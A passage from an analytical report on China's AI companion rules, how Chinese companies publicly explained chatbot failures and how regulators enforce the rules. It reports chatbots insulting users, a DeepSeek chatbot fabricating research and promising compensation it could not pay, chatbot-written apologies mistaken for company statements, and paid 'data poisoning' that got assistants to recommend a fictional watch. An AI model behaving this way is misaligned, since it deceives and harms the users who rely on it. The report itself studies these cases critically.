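If the broken crisis detector may affect the public interest, the company must send the provincial office a new assessment report, which could bring the fault to an official's attention. The draft would have covered such a fault more clearly, because its trigger also mentioned risks to the lawful rights of individuals. But the report has no deadline in hours or days and may arrive long after the company has fixed the fault.

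Authorities penalise violations under other laws where those laws provide a suitable penalty. Otherwise, Article 30 lets them warn or publicly criticise the provider, order corrections and have it suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes actual harm. This higher fine is mandatory in City-Yuwa's translation, but Latham & Watkins treats it as discretionary.

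A fine of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, is trivial for ByteDance or Tencent. The maximum fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law is 50 times as high. An order to close a popular companion app would cost its owner far more than the 200,000 yuan fine, so the threat of closure is probably the main deterrent.

### What changed from the December 2025 draft

The CAC published the draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The final rules cover fewer services and drop some of the most demanding safeguards, but they are stricter about minors and add fines.

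| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with people | The interaction must be sustained, and a list of exclusions applies |
| Explicit suicide threats | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and makes the contact, with no human takeover |
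| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, and consent for other services under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and warnings, with no such ban |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Report to the authorities | Required for users with major safety hazards | Not required |
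| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The loss of human takeover matters most when a user is at immediate risk of suicide. Without it, a chatbot that failed to help the user, or made them worse, may keep handling the conversation while the company tries to reach a relative. However, providing takeover would require a large service to have trained staff at all hours, and a small service might not be able to afford them.

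The change for older users is easier to defend. A ban on imitating relatives would have protected a confused widower from a chatbot that posed as his son to get money, but it would also have stopped a widow from choosing to talk to an imitation of her late husband. The final rules still forbid manipulation that leads users into harmful decisions, which addresses the widower's case more directly.

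### The withdrawal of custom agents

Three of China's largest chatbot services closed their custom agents, the characters and assistants that users had built or chosen, around the time the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao was first, ending the feature on 30 June. It had removed popular characters earlier that month, including Xiang Liu from the drama *Lost You Forever*, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (2026). ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would close theirs on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Qwen's human-like and user-made agents were to close on 10 July, according to Wallstreetcn's *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026).

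The companies treated users' data differently. Doubao let people view and save their conversations until 15 October. Qwen users could export theirs from an updated version of the app, but lost access to them after the feature closed, according to Beijing Business Today's *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (2026). Yuanbao stopped displaying the conversations when it closed the feature and said it would clear them under its data rules, as Southern Metropolis Daily reported in *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (2026).

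*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users protested at losing their chat histories. Some users who spoke to Yicai or posted online objected to the closure itself. They had spent a long time with their agents and suggested paid access or identity checks instead (*豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*, 2026). By September, some users described an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

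Article 16 of the companion rules requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat histories, and Article 20 requires notice before a service ends. Yuanbao closed its agents two weeks before these duties took effect. If it had waited until then, its users would have had a much better claim to a copy of their chats.

The rules were probably the main reason for the closures, although they did not require them. A person who works in AI content safety told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies withdrew the agents because they had not completed new security assessments. Doubao's notice mentioned only a "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes the internet commentator Liu Dingding, who thinks the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with little commercial value. Character chats use a lot of computing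 power.

ByteDance stayed in the companion business, directing Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate role-play app, where they could create new agents. Separating the two apps makes sense under the rules because ByteDance can then present Doubao as a general assistant while the extra duties apply to Maoxiang. The separation does not by itself make conversations on either app safer. The closures also removed tool-like agents that fall outside the rules, and Tencent and Alibaba did not tell Southern Metropolis Daily whether these would return.

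### Arguments for and against the rules

Supporters of the rules can point to how many children confide in AI. In 2025 Sun Hongyan's team at the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 pupils, and nearly half turned to AI when something troubled them, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026). Dong Bihui's commentary *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026) cites a hospital team in Wenzhou that surveyed more than 40,000 pupils and found that excessive AI use interfered with normal life for about 13% of them. Because these surveys concern AI in general, they support protecting minors better than they support separate rules for companion apps. They also can't show whether AI use caused the children's loneliness or resulted from it.

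A better argument is that messages that each comply with the rules can together amount to manipulation. Chen Zihan (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, describes a shift from governing content to governing relationships. To find such manipulation, someone has to examine the whole conversation and the design that keeps it going, as the companion rules at least partly require.

Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship to have with a chatbot and intervenes mainly over suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and also protects their social relationships. The American approach is somewhat persuasive when the users are adults. A woman who prefers her chatbot to her colleagues may be choosing poorly, but it is less clear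 that a regulator should stop her than that someone should intervene when she plans to kill herself.

Companies object to the cost and to unclear standards. Some warned that rigid rules would impede innovation, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. Article 3 provides for supervision graded by type and risk, but Yicai noted in July that the authorities had not published the standards for it. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state institute for the information industry, argues in Cui Shuang's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that the rules add safeguards without slowing the industry. Huang expects higher costs in the short term and fewer low-quality agents designed to attract traffic. That forecast may prove right for Maoxiang and similar apps, but it doesn't help a user whose agent disappeared with its memory of two years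 of conversation.

The safeguards also reduce users' privacy. A reporter for People's Daily Overseas Edition found that apps such as EVE and MoMood now ask adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Users who chose a chatbot because it was anonymous may not want to give it a relative's number, especially if they are thinking about suicide. These users may move to a general chatbot, where the crisis duties might not apply.

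Other critics want the rules to go further. Dong and Wang think the rules' categories of vulnerable users are too crude and would take a user's mental condition into account. An unstable 30-year-old currently has fewer protections than a stable 17-year-old. Cui Jingzi (2026), in *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, wants chatbots used for counselling to state clearly that they have no professional qualifications, and wants better-coordinated remedies for people harmed by a service. Yao Rong, an education professor, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that pop-up reminders do not prove that a platform has done its duty if its design still encourages dependence. Inspectors can easily check for the two-hour reminder, but users can dismiss it with one tap and keep talking.

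## How companies have explained chatbot failures to the public

The public usually learns of a chatbot failure in China from a user's screenshot, and then from a short reply the company posts. Neither the Interim Measures nor the companion rules require such a reply, so the company decides what to include. In the best-known cases since 2023, companies mostly replied within days and named a general cause, but gave outsiders little basis for judging whether the failure could happen again.

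### Yuanbao's insults over a piece of code

On 2 January 2026, a user with the handle Jianghan complained about Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot on the social media platform RedNote. According to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026), Jianghan had asked it to fix a bug that stopped an emoji feature from responding to double clicks. Yuanbao called the request "stupid", told Jianghan to "get lost" and recommended a plugin instead. It produced insults twice within two hours, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post article. Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording, and said the prompts had contained no prohibited or sensitive language.

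Tencent apologised on Saturday in the comments under the post. It blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and said it had started an internal investigation. It also said its system logs contained no evidence that an employee had typed the insults, as some people online suspected. In the longer version of the reply that Li translated, the company added that the user had done nothing to trigger the insults.

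The log check was useful because screenshots are easy to fake, and users sometimes provoke a chatbot and then post only its reply. Tencent in effect confirmed that the insults were real and cleared the user of blame.

The same logs could probably have shown how many other people had received similar replies. Tens of millions of people use the service every day, so even a one-in-a-million fault could produce insults daily, and calling the fault "low-probability" means little. The technology news site TechNode wrote that multiple users had shared screenshots, while The Star mentions only Jianghan. Tencent could have cleared this up by publishing the number of people who received such replies.

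Two outbursts within two hours are also unlikely to come from a purely random fault. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance of both in two given conversations would be one in a trillion. More likely, something in the requests or the earlier replies made an insult more probable. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one hostile answer can lead to another. An analyst whom Li cites guessed that the model had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes in its training data. That would be consistent with a conversation about code, but nobody outside Tencent has the evidence to test it.

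In the reply as these outlets reported it, Tencent did not give a technical cause, mention a report to any regulator, or name the model that wrote the insults, although Yuanbao offered both Tencent's Hunyuan and DeepSeek's R1. Article 14 of the Interim Measures would require a report only if the insults were illegal content, which is debatable. Business Insider and Li both mention the CAC's draft companion rules, but the CAC published them six days before the complaint, so they were not a response to it.

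Jianghan's post had disappeared by Monday morning, and it is unclear from the coverage who deleted it. Tencent had apologized in a comment under that post, so the apology presumably disappeared too. The company's words are therefore recorded mainly in news reports and other people's screenshots.

### The obscene New Year greeting

On Chinese New Year's Eve, 16 February, a man in Xi'an used Yuanbao to make a greeting image. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) reported that he kept wanting changes and gave about five instructions, none of which contained prohibited words. The earlier images were disappointing but harmless. The last one had an obscenity about his mother in place of the New Year wishes.

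Yuanbao's official account apologised in a comment under a post about the incident. It attributed the insult to abnormal output while the model was processing a conversation with several requests and replies, and said it had urgently corrected the problem. The case was in the news by 25 February, nine days after New Year's Eve. The reports do not give dates for the man's complaint or Tencent's comment, so it is unclear how quickly the company reacted.

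"Multi-turn" is slightly more specific than the January explanation, but it describes only when the fault occurred. It doesn't explain why, since many chatbot conversations have several turns without ending in an obscenity. The detail fits the gap in the national testing standard, which tests single answers rather than conversations.

Tencent did not explain what it had corrected. It might have retrained the model, added a filter or blocked one phrase, and these fixes would protect users to very different degrees. A filter that checks only the chat text, for example, could miss an insult inside a picture. As in January, the reported reply did not include the number of affected users or mention a regulator.

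Tencent had promised in January to prevent similar incidents, which raised the question of whether the two insults had the same cause. TechNode and Wallstreetcn both mentioned the earlier case, but neither reported any findings from the January investigation. According to the AI-written summary in the OECD entry on the New Year image, Tencent acknowledged similar past issues. The two news reports do not support this, because the journalists made the connection themselves. The causes may well have been different, since code and images are different tasks. If they were the same, the January correction was not enough to prevent the second insult.

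Tencent closed Yuanbao's custom agents in June, but probably because of the companion rules and not because of these insults.

### A watch and a study tablet for children

Chinese companies had faced similar complaints about children's devices before. In August 2024 a parent in Henan posted the answer a 360 Kid's Smartwatch gave when asked whether Chinese people are the smartest in the world. The answer, quoted in VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024), mocked Chinese people's faces, called the stupid ones "the stupidest in the world", and questioned whether China had invented the compass, gunpowder, papermaking and printing.

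According to VOA, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, responded on 22 August, the same day as the post, though the China Media Project (2024) dates the complaint to 21 August. Zhou said the answer did not come from AI in the strict sense, because the watch had taken it from public websites. He added that the company had removed the harmful information and was upgrading the watch to "an AI version". According to RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”*, Zhou apologised, the company took the watch off the market until the update was ready, and its shares fell by 3.69% the next day.

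Zhou's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The watch ran software from May 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and introduced its answer as coming from 360's search service. But the China Media Project found that 360's online shop advertised the watch as having an "AI voice support function". Both the explanation and the advertisement could be true, since a device can use AI to recognise a child's speech and then read out a web page.

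The distinction matters legally because the Interim Measures apply only to generative AI. If the watch only repeated text from a website, Article 14 would not have required 360 to report the answer, though other content rules could still apply.

The promised upgrade could also cause new problems, since Zhou admitted that even the latest AI sometimes gives nonsensical answers. Experts interviewed by the Beijing News agreed that companies cannot prevent every such answer, but the China Media Project noted that none of them wanted to be named. Other devices had similar failures that summer. OECD's *Chinese Children's AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024) lists answers that slandered Mao Zedong and denied the Nanjing Massacre. According to its AI-written summary, the manufacturers (360, Xiaomi and Little Genius) deleted the answers and said they would moderate content better, but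 blamed outside data or unofficial firmware.

The study tablet case, from October 2023, may not have involved a chatbot's output. Social media users shared photos of a parent's complaint that an iFlytek tablet contained an essay calling Mao "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution. Reuters reported the complaint in *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao* but could not verify the account. According to the Chinese outlet Cailianshe, which Reuters cited, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, blamed a supplier that had provided the content for trial. Liu said the company had punished the supplier and its own staff and strengthened its content review.

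VOA and the China Media Project both treat the essay as AI output. The company's account suggests otherwise, as does an article by Tongzhou Old Cat (2023), which reports that when the parent complained, customer service replied that the essay "has been reviewed". That sounds more like a text in a library than an answer a model had just written. If the essay did come from a library, the failure would be harder to excuse, because a reviewer could have read it before any child did.

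iFlytek permanently removed the content and began a systematic investigation, according to Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0” Amidst Stock Price Hitting Daily Limit*. Its shares fell by 9.97% on 24 October, which wiped out more than 10 billion yuan of market value. Pandaily considers the essay the most probable reason. But iFlytek's profits were already weak: Jiemian's *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news* reported a 76% drop in net income over the first three quarters.

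### When the chatbot seems to speak for the company

DeepSeek's chatbot has produced apologies and promises that users could mistake for the company's own. In June 2025 a user complained that the chatbot had invented a research result, along with the research team and its commercial progress. When the user pointed out the error, the chatbot apologised and offered compensation. According to Jingshi Live Streaming's *Netizens claim DeepSeek promised compensation of 3000 yuan due to incorrect information* (2025), the user said the money had not arrived. Courts would have to decide whether such a promise binds the company, but a chatbot's apology does not show that anyone at the company knows about the error.

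The next month, media outlets spread false information about the actor Wang Yibo that DeepSeek's model had made up, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025). One headline in the entry says DeepSeek's supposed apology to Wang was fake. This complicates public disclosure because a journalist who asks a chatbot about its own mistakes may get a convincing statement that no employee has seen.

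Something similar may have happened in August 2026, when users noticed that DeepSeek gave them nicknames in its visible reasoning, the working notes it displays before an answer. The names ranged from the affectionate "Momo" to "this thing". 雷科技's *细思恐极！DeepSeek竟背地里偷偷给用户取外号，网友吵翻了* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had told the news outlet Caijing that the names were temporary placeholders with no malicious meaning, and that the system did not store them or carry them over to other conversations.

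Two articles give reason to doubt that the company wrote this. 三言财经's *“赛博闷骚”，DeepSeek被曝偷偷给用户取外号* (2026), published the day before, attributed almost the same explanation to an ordinary internet user. 新浪乐迷公社's *AI模型DeepSeek真的会怼人吗？* (2026) quotes the reply in the first person. The speaker says it has no long-term memory and forgets who the user is, which sounds like a chatbot answering a question about itself. That page is labelled as AI-written, so its quotation is weak evidence. A signed statement on DeepSeek's website would have removed the doubt.

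The nickname story also shows why a log check matters. One widely shared screenshot showed DeepSeek swearing at a user and telling them to get lost, much as Yuanbao had in January. The user later published the prompt behind it, in which they had asked for sharp language, allowed swearing and instructed the model to ignore irrelevant moral demands. Without the prompt, readers could not have distinguished this case from an unprovoked insult.

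### A shop's automatic reply and a watch that did not exist

Companies that use AI also blame it for their mistakes. In August 2026 a customer commented on a post by the cosmetics brand Muziyan, saying she would buy the product if male employees tried it the same way. The shop's account replied that it looked forward to hearing about her experience after she and a male employee tried it together. Many people found this disrespectful to women and called for a boycott. On 6 August the brand apologised and blamed abnormal output from its automatic AI reply system, according to 后浪视频's *木子言道歉称不当回复是AI系统异常* (2026).

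Muziyan blamed AI, whereas 360 said AI had not written the answer. Outsiders could not check either claim. Under the Interim Measures, the provider is responsible for generated content, so blaming the AI would not help a company that counts as the provider, though it may sound better than blaming an employee.

The state broadcaster exposed another failure on 15 March 2026, during its annual consumer rights gala. At the broadcaster's request, an industry insider used commercial software to promote a fictional smartwatch, the Apollo-9, and chatbots then recommended it. The China Media Project (2026) describes a growing industry paid to manipulate AI assistants' answers to consumers. After the broadcast, regulators and experts warned about such "data poisoning" (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). An ordinary user might never have complained about the watch, because a false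 recommendation looks just like a real one.

### The responses compared

In the table, "none reported" means that the coverage mentions no public statement by a regulator about that case.

| Failure | Who made it public | First company response | Cause the company gave | Did a regulator speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek tablet, October 2023 | A parent | Within about three days | Text from a supplier | None reported |
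| 360 watch, August 2024 | A parent | Same or next day | Text from public websites | None reported |
| Yuanbao code insults, January 2026 | The user | Next day | Rare anomaly in the model's output | None reported |
| Yuanbao New Year image, February 2026 | The user | Unclear, but within nine days of the image | Abnormal output in a multi-turn dialogue | None reported |
| Apollo-9 watch, March 2026 | State television | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with a general warning about data poisoning |
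| Muziyan reply, August 2026 | Social media users | Unclear | Abnormal output from an AI reply system | None reported |
| DeepSeek nicknames, August 2026 | Users | Within about a day, if the company wrote the reply | Temporary labels in the model's reasoning | None reported |

iFlytek and 360, the companies that blamed an outside source, reportedly took the strongest action. iFlytek punished staff and 360 withdrew a product. One reason may be that both failures touched on national history or pride, which is much more dangerous for a Chinese company than rudeness about an emoji. Text from a supplier or website is also easier to trace and delete than a tendency in a model. Tencent had no source text to delete because its model had written the offending sentence on the spot.

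### Why public cases are a poor measure

Six of the seven failures became public because ordinary people posted about them. Such posts depend on someone noticing the failure, saving it and being willing to show it to strangers. An unprovoked insult easily meets these conditions, but a user may not notice a slightly wrong medical answer, and one who received obscene content during a private role play has good reason to keep quiet.

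The cases therefore can't show how often chatbots misbehave or which company's chatbot is worst. Two published insults from Yuanbao do not prove that it is ruder than Doubao, which had more users at the time. The January story may also have made journalists more interested in the February one. International databases don't help, because they draw on the same news. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* classifies the January insults as psychological harm but includes no independent investigation.

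It is even harder to tell whether the companies reported these failures to the authorities. Reports under Article 14 need not become public, so Tencent could have sent the CAC a full account on 3 January without mentioning it on RedNote. Officials could also have questioned the company privately. Neither the public apology nor the absence of a published report shows whether Tencent reported the failure.

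### What a fuller explanation could include

A company has good reasons to keep its first reply short. Engineers can rarely explain a model's behaviour within a day, and a hasty explanation may be wrong. If the company published the exact conditions that produced an insult, other users might try to reproduce it. The company also has to protect the privacy of the person who complained.

These reasons don't justify a company saying nothing more after its first public response. The cyber incident measures already require operators to review reportable incidents privately within 30 days, and a chatbot company could publish a short review in the same period. It could include the number of similar replies in its logs, the type of correction, and the results of testing that correction on long conversations. This wouldn't reveal a user's messages or show others how to make the chatbot produce insults.

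Few companies are likely to volunteer the number of times their chatbots have insulted users. A company that did would look worse than a competitor that had never counted, and bad publicity can be expensive, as iFlytek's stock market loss shows. Requiring every large provider to publish its count would reduce this disadvantage, because readers could compare Yuanbao's figures with those of Doubao and DeepSeek.

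## How regulators have enforced the rules

Chinese regulators can demand many of the details that companies leave out of their public apologies. They can also warn a company, have app stores remove its product, suspend its service or fine it. In the published cases they have mostly used the milder measures, and most of their action over AI content has targeted the people who posted it online.

### The regulators' tools

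The table lists the main measures, starting with the mildest.

| Measure | What it involves | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Officials examine the service, and the provider must explain how it works. | Article 19 of the Interim Measures |
| Regulatory interview | Officials summon managers, question them and demand corrections. | Article 29 of the companion rules; the Interim Measures do not mention interviews |
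| Correction order, often with a warning | The provider must fix the problem by a set date. | Article 21 of the Interim Measures |
| Public criticism | The authorities circulate a notice criticising the provider. | Article 21 |
| Removal from app stores | Officials tell the stores to stop offering the app. | Not in Article 21, but common in practice |
| Suspension | The provider must stop offering the service. | Article 21, if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious |
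| Fine | The company, a responsible manager or both must pay. | Other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law |
| Referral to the police | The police impose a public security penalty or open a criminal case. | Article 21, for public security violations and crimes |

The order is only approximate. Removal from app stores could ruin a start-up that depends on new downloads, while a small fine would hardly affect a large company.

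Under Article 19 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, a provider under inspection must explain where its training data came from, what types of data it used, how staff labelled them and how its algorithm works. The article does not mention past failures or conversation logs, but it also requires the provider to give "necessary" technical and data support, which could well include them. The CAC could therefore have asked Tencent how many users Yuanbao had insulted, a number Tencent did not give in its public apologies.

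Interviews are quicker than formal penalties, and regulators seem to use them far more often. In 2025 the internet regulator in Changsha, the capital of Hunan, held 259 enforcement interviews and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. These figures cover internet enforcement in general, so the ratio for AI companies may be different.

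### Penalties borrowed from other laws

Article 21 of the Interim Measures sets no fines of its own. When a provider breaks the Measures, officials penalise it under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the law on scientific and technological progress, or another statute or administrative regulation. If none of these sets a penalty, officials may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections. In such cases, they can also suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

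The penalty therefore depends heavily on which statute covers the failure. If a chatbot leaks a million users' conversations, its provider could face large fines under the laws on cybersecurity and personal information. A provider that never discloses who its service is for breaks Article 10 of the Measures, but it risks only a warning at first unless another law also covers the omission. If a chatbot insults someone, the penalty would depend largely on whether officials treated the insult as content that a statute or administrative regulation prohibits.

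Fines under the Cybersecurity Law rose on 1 January 2026. The most serious violations can now bring fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for an individual, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The maximum company fine is small for Tencent or ByteDance. The fine on individuals may be a better deterrent, since a manager who hides an incident could lose several years' pay.

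Because the penalties come from several laws, authorities other than the CAC can also penalize companies. In September 2025 the police announced a penalty against a company that supplies training data for AI models, according to Merits & Tree's monthly digest. The company had processed people's faces and other biometric data without first doing the privacy assessment that the Personal Information Protection Law requires. The police also ordered it to make corrections. A chatbot company whose model revealed personal data could face action from both the police and the CAC over the same incident.

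### The 2026 campaign and its predecessor

Much of the enforcement happens in campaigns. The CAC chooses problems to target for a few months, and local offices carry out most of the enforcement. The 2026 campaign against AI misuse began in April and had two phases. The CAC's July statement gives the results of the first phase, and its 2 September statement gives those of the second. The figures for the 2025 campaign come from CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). All the figures in the table are minimums.

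| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts | Products or services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, April to 20 June | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 AI products |
| 2026, first phase, to 6 July | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents |
| 2026, second phase, to 2 September | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 websites and apps |

The September figures can't include the first phase, because their totals for items and products are lower than July's. The two phases total more than 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts, if the CAC counted nothing twice. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the September figures without mentioning the earlier phase, so its readers would probably underestimate the campaign's size.

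The first phase focused more on AI companies. It targeted models without the required filing or registration, weak safety filters, missing labels and "data poisoning". Data poisoning is the manipulation of AI answers, which state television had exposed in March with its fictional smartwatch. The CAC also opened a special channel for public complaints about AI. The second phase turned to how people use AI, targeting false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation of real people, and harm to minors. From the first phase to the second, the number of accounts nearly doubled and the number of products fell by more than four fifths.

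According to the CAC, the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had responded by strictly checking raw training material, limiting prohibited output and improving labels for AI-made content. The July statement gives slightly more detail on other developers. Zhipu had built a review model that cross-checks difficult cases, such as when a user's intention changes during a conversation. DeepSeek had added software that looks for malicious samples when it collects and prepares data. In Zhejiang, officials had companies run frequent regression tests, which repeat old tests to check that a fault has not come back.

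Some of these changes may help with long conversations, which the national testing standard doesn't cover. But neither statement includes measurements from before or after the changes, so readers can't tell whether Yuanbao now produces fewer obscene or insulting answers than it did in February.

The 2025 campaign targeted face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels. The first phase of the 2026 campaign dealt with four times as many products and about six times as many items as officials had reported by 20 June 2025, though it had also run for a few weeks longer. These totals alone don't show that AI misuse grew sixfold in a year, because they also depend on how hard local officials look and how they count.

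TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that by 12 June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office had made platforms remove more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. If the CAC used the same definitions, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the items and three quarters of the products in the national total eight days later. Many large platforms are in Shanghai, which explains part of this, but people misuse AI all over China, and it seems unlikely that the other provinces had so little to remove. For 2026, the analyst Tian Feng told Southern Metropolis Daily that Shanghai had removed 14,000 agents, but the CAC gave the same number for all AI products nationwide, so Tian probably confused the two figures.

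In July 2026 the CAC began a separate four-month campaign to protect minors online. According to the Beijing News, its targets include AI software with unsuitable characters that give suggestive or vulgar replies. The second phase covers harmful content in the chat functions of children's smartwatches. The campaign began nearly two years after a parent complained about the 360 watch, and its notice is one of the few to name a type of device involved in a well-known failure.

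### Who gets punished, and for what

The published cases fall into three groups: missing paperwork or labels, misuse by users, and the behaviour of the model itself. Some belong to more than one, and the table sorts them by the main reason for the action.

| Main reason | Case | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing paperwork or labels | Websites offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT, 2024 | Unspecified punishment |
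| Missing paperwork or labels | Face-swap app in Zhejiang, September 2025 | Removal from app stores |
| Missing paperwork or labels | CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, April 2026 | Interviews, correction orders and warnings |
| Misuse by users | 13,421 accounts with unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | Penalties on the accounts |
| The model's behaviour | AI app in Guangdong, second quarter of 2025 | Removal and a warning |
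| The model's behaviour | Chat platform in Chongqing, December 2025 | Correction order and a warning |
| The model's behaviour | The companion app Zhumengdao, before July 2026 | Regulatory interview |
| The model's behaviour | The companion app EchoMe, May 2026 | Removal for correction |

The Zhejiang app let users put new faces into photos and videos. According to the CAC's account in Merits & Tree's digest, the company had not carried out the required security assessment or clearly labelled the results. The CAC found "relatively large" safety risks and cited the Interim Measures and three other sets of rules. Officials ordered app stores to remove the app because of the missing assessment and labels, and the account does not mention any victim of a fake video.

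The labelling case of April 2026 involved much better-known products. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) names CapCut, a video editor; Dreamina, an image and video generator; and Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. The news aggregator gmt8press's translation of the notice, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), lists interviews, correction orders and warnings. China Daily (2026) reported that officials also penalised the individuals responsible. None of these accounts mentions a fine, although the higher maximum fines had been in force for almost four months.

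In the first half of 2024, regulators punished several website operators. Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the CAC published the names of some who had offered ChatGPT on the mainland. The violation was offering the service at all, regardless of what the chatbot told customers.

The largest enforcement figures by far concern misuse by users. In February 2026 regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, many of them fabricated stories or impersonations of public figures, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The examples in the CAC's September statement likewise include 23 social media accounts, some of which had posted fake disaster scenes or absurd versions of classic novels, but only four AI services. The agents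 on those four services had sexual material in their cover images, descriptions and generated dialogue.

Penalties for what a chatbot wrote are rarer. In the clearest case, the chat function of an AI platform in Rongchang, a district of Chongqing, generated prohibited material. The district regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures, set a deadline for corrections and formally warned the responsible staff, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Regulators in Guangdong removed an app that had generated vulgar audio and text, as MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025) reported. Chongqing regulators also penalised four providers for a mix of illegal services and content violations, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative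 services, content violations*.

Even in the Rongchang and Guangdong cases, regulators relied on failures in the companies' safeguards as well as on the output. In Rongchang, the operator had not set up the required security and content-checking systems. In Guangdong, an on-site inspection found that the app's review was inadequate and that the company had no cybersecurity management system. This approach is understandable because an inspector can easily establish that a company has no system for catching bad output, while any model can produce some and it is hard to decide how much is too much. A company whose compliance paperwork is in order may therefore be harder to punish, even if its model behaves badly.

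Companion apps have attracted more attention for their behaviour. Regulators interviewed Zhumengdao because its virtual characters generated vulgar content, Southern Metropolis Daily noted on 13 July 2026. The same newspaper brought EchoMe to the authorities' attention. Its reporters tested several companion apps in April and May and found sexually suggestive dialogue and teen modes that anyone could skip with one tap. On 28 May the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district told the newspaper that it had urged EchoMe to withdraw from app stores and make corrections.

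Misuse by users is clearly the most common type of case in the public record as a whole. Among the cases against AI companies, paperwork and behaviour are about equally common, but the behaviour cases mostly involve sexual or vulgar content. None of the published cases above involves an insult, a false accusation or encouragement of self-harm, and none involves a penalty for the output of a big general chatbot. ByteDance is the only large company among the table's company cases, and its case was about labels.

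These cases also do not show that regulators enforce the Article 14 duty to report illegal output. The Rongchang platform generated prohibited material, which should have triggered that duty if the operator discovered it. MLex's summary lists weak systems and a failure to block content among the violations, but not a failure to report. Perhaps the operator had not noticed the material, or officials considered the other violations enough to act on.

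### What the regulators publish

The CAC publishes campaign totals and a few examples, and local offices publish some cases. The detail varies a lot. The April notice names its three products, but the September statement replaces part of each name with asterisks. The Rongchang case appears in the table of contents of Merits & Tree's December digest as a penalty on "a website platform" in the district.

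The September statement also omits what happened to each service. It lists warnings, fines, removal and closure as possible measures for those that refused to make corrections, but doesn't match them to the four AI services or give the size of any fine. Because the names are partly hidden, a parent whose child uses one of the four would have to guess which service it is, and still wouldn't know whether it had improved.

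The statements do not give the number of Article 14 reports companies filed or interviews officials held about chatbots. They also omit the information that would help other developers most: what the model wrote, how many people saw it, why it happened and whether the correction worked. Removing 5.61 million items is a large administrative effort, but the total counts a fabricated video with millions of views the same as a post nobody read.

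People outside China have even less information. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, records the September totals as a single event, so a researcher could not count chatbot failures separately from the fake disaster videos.

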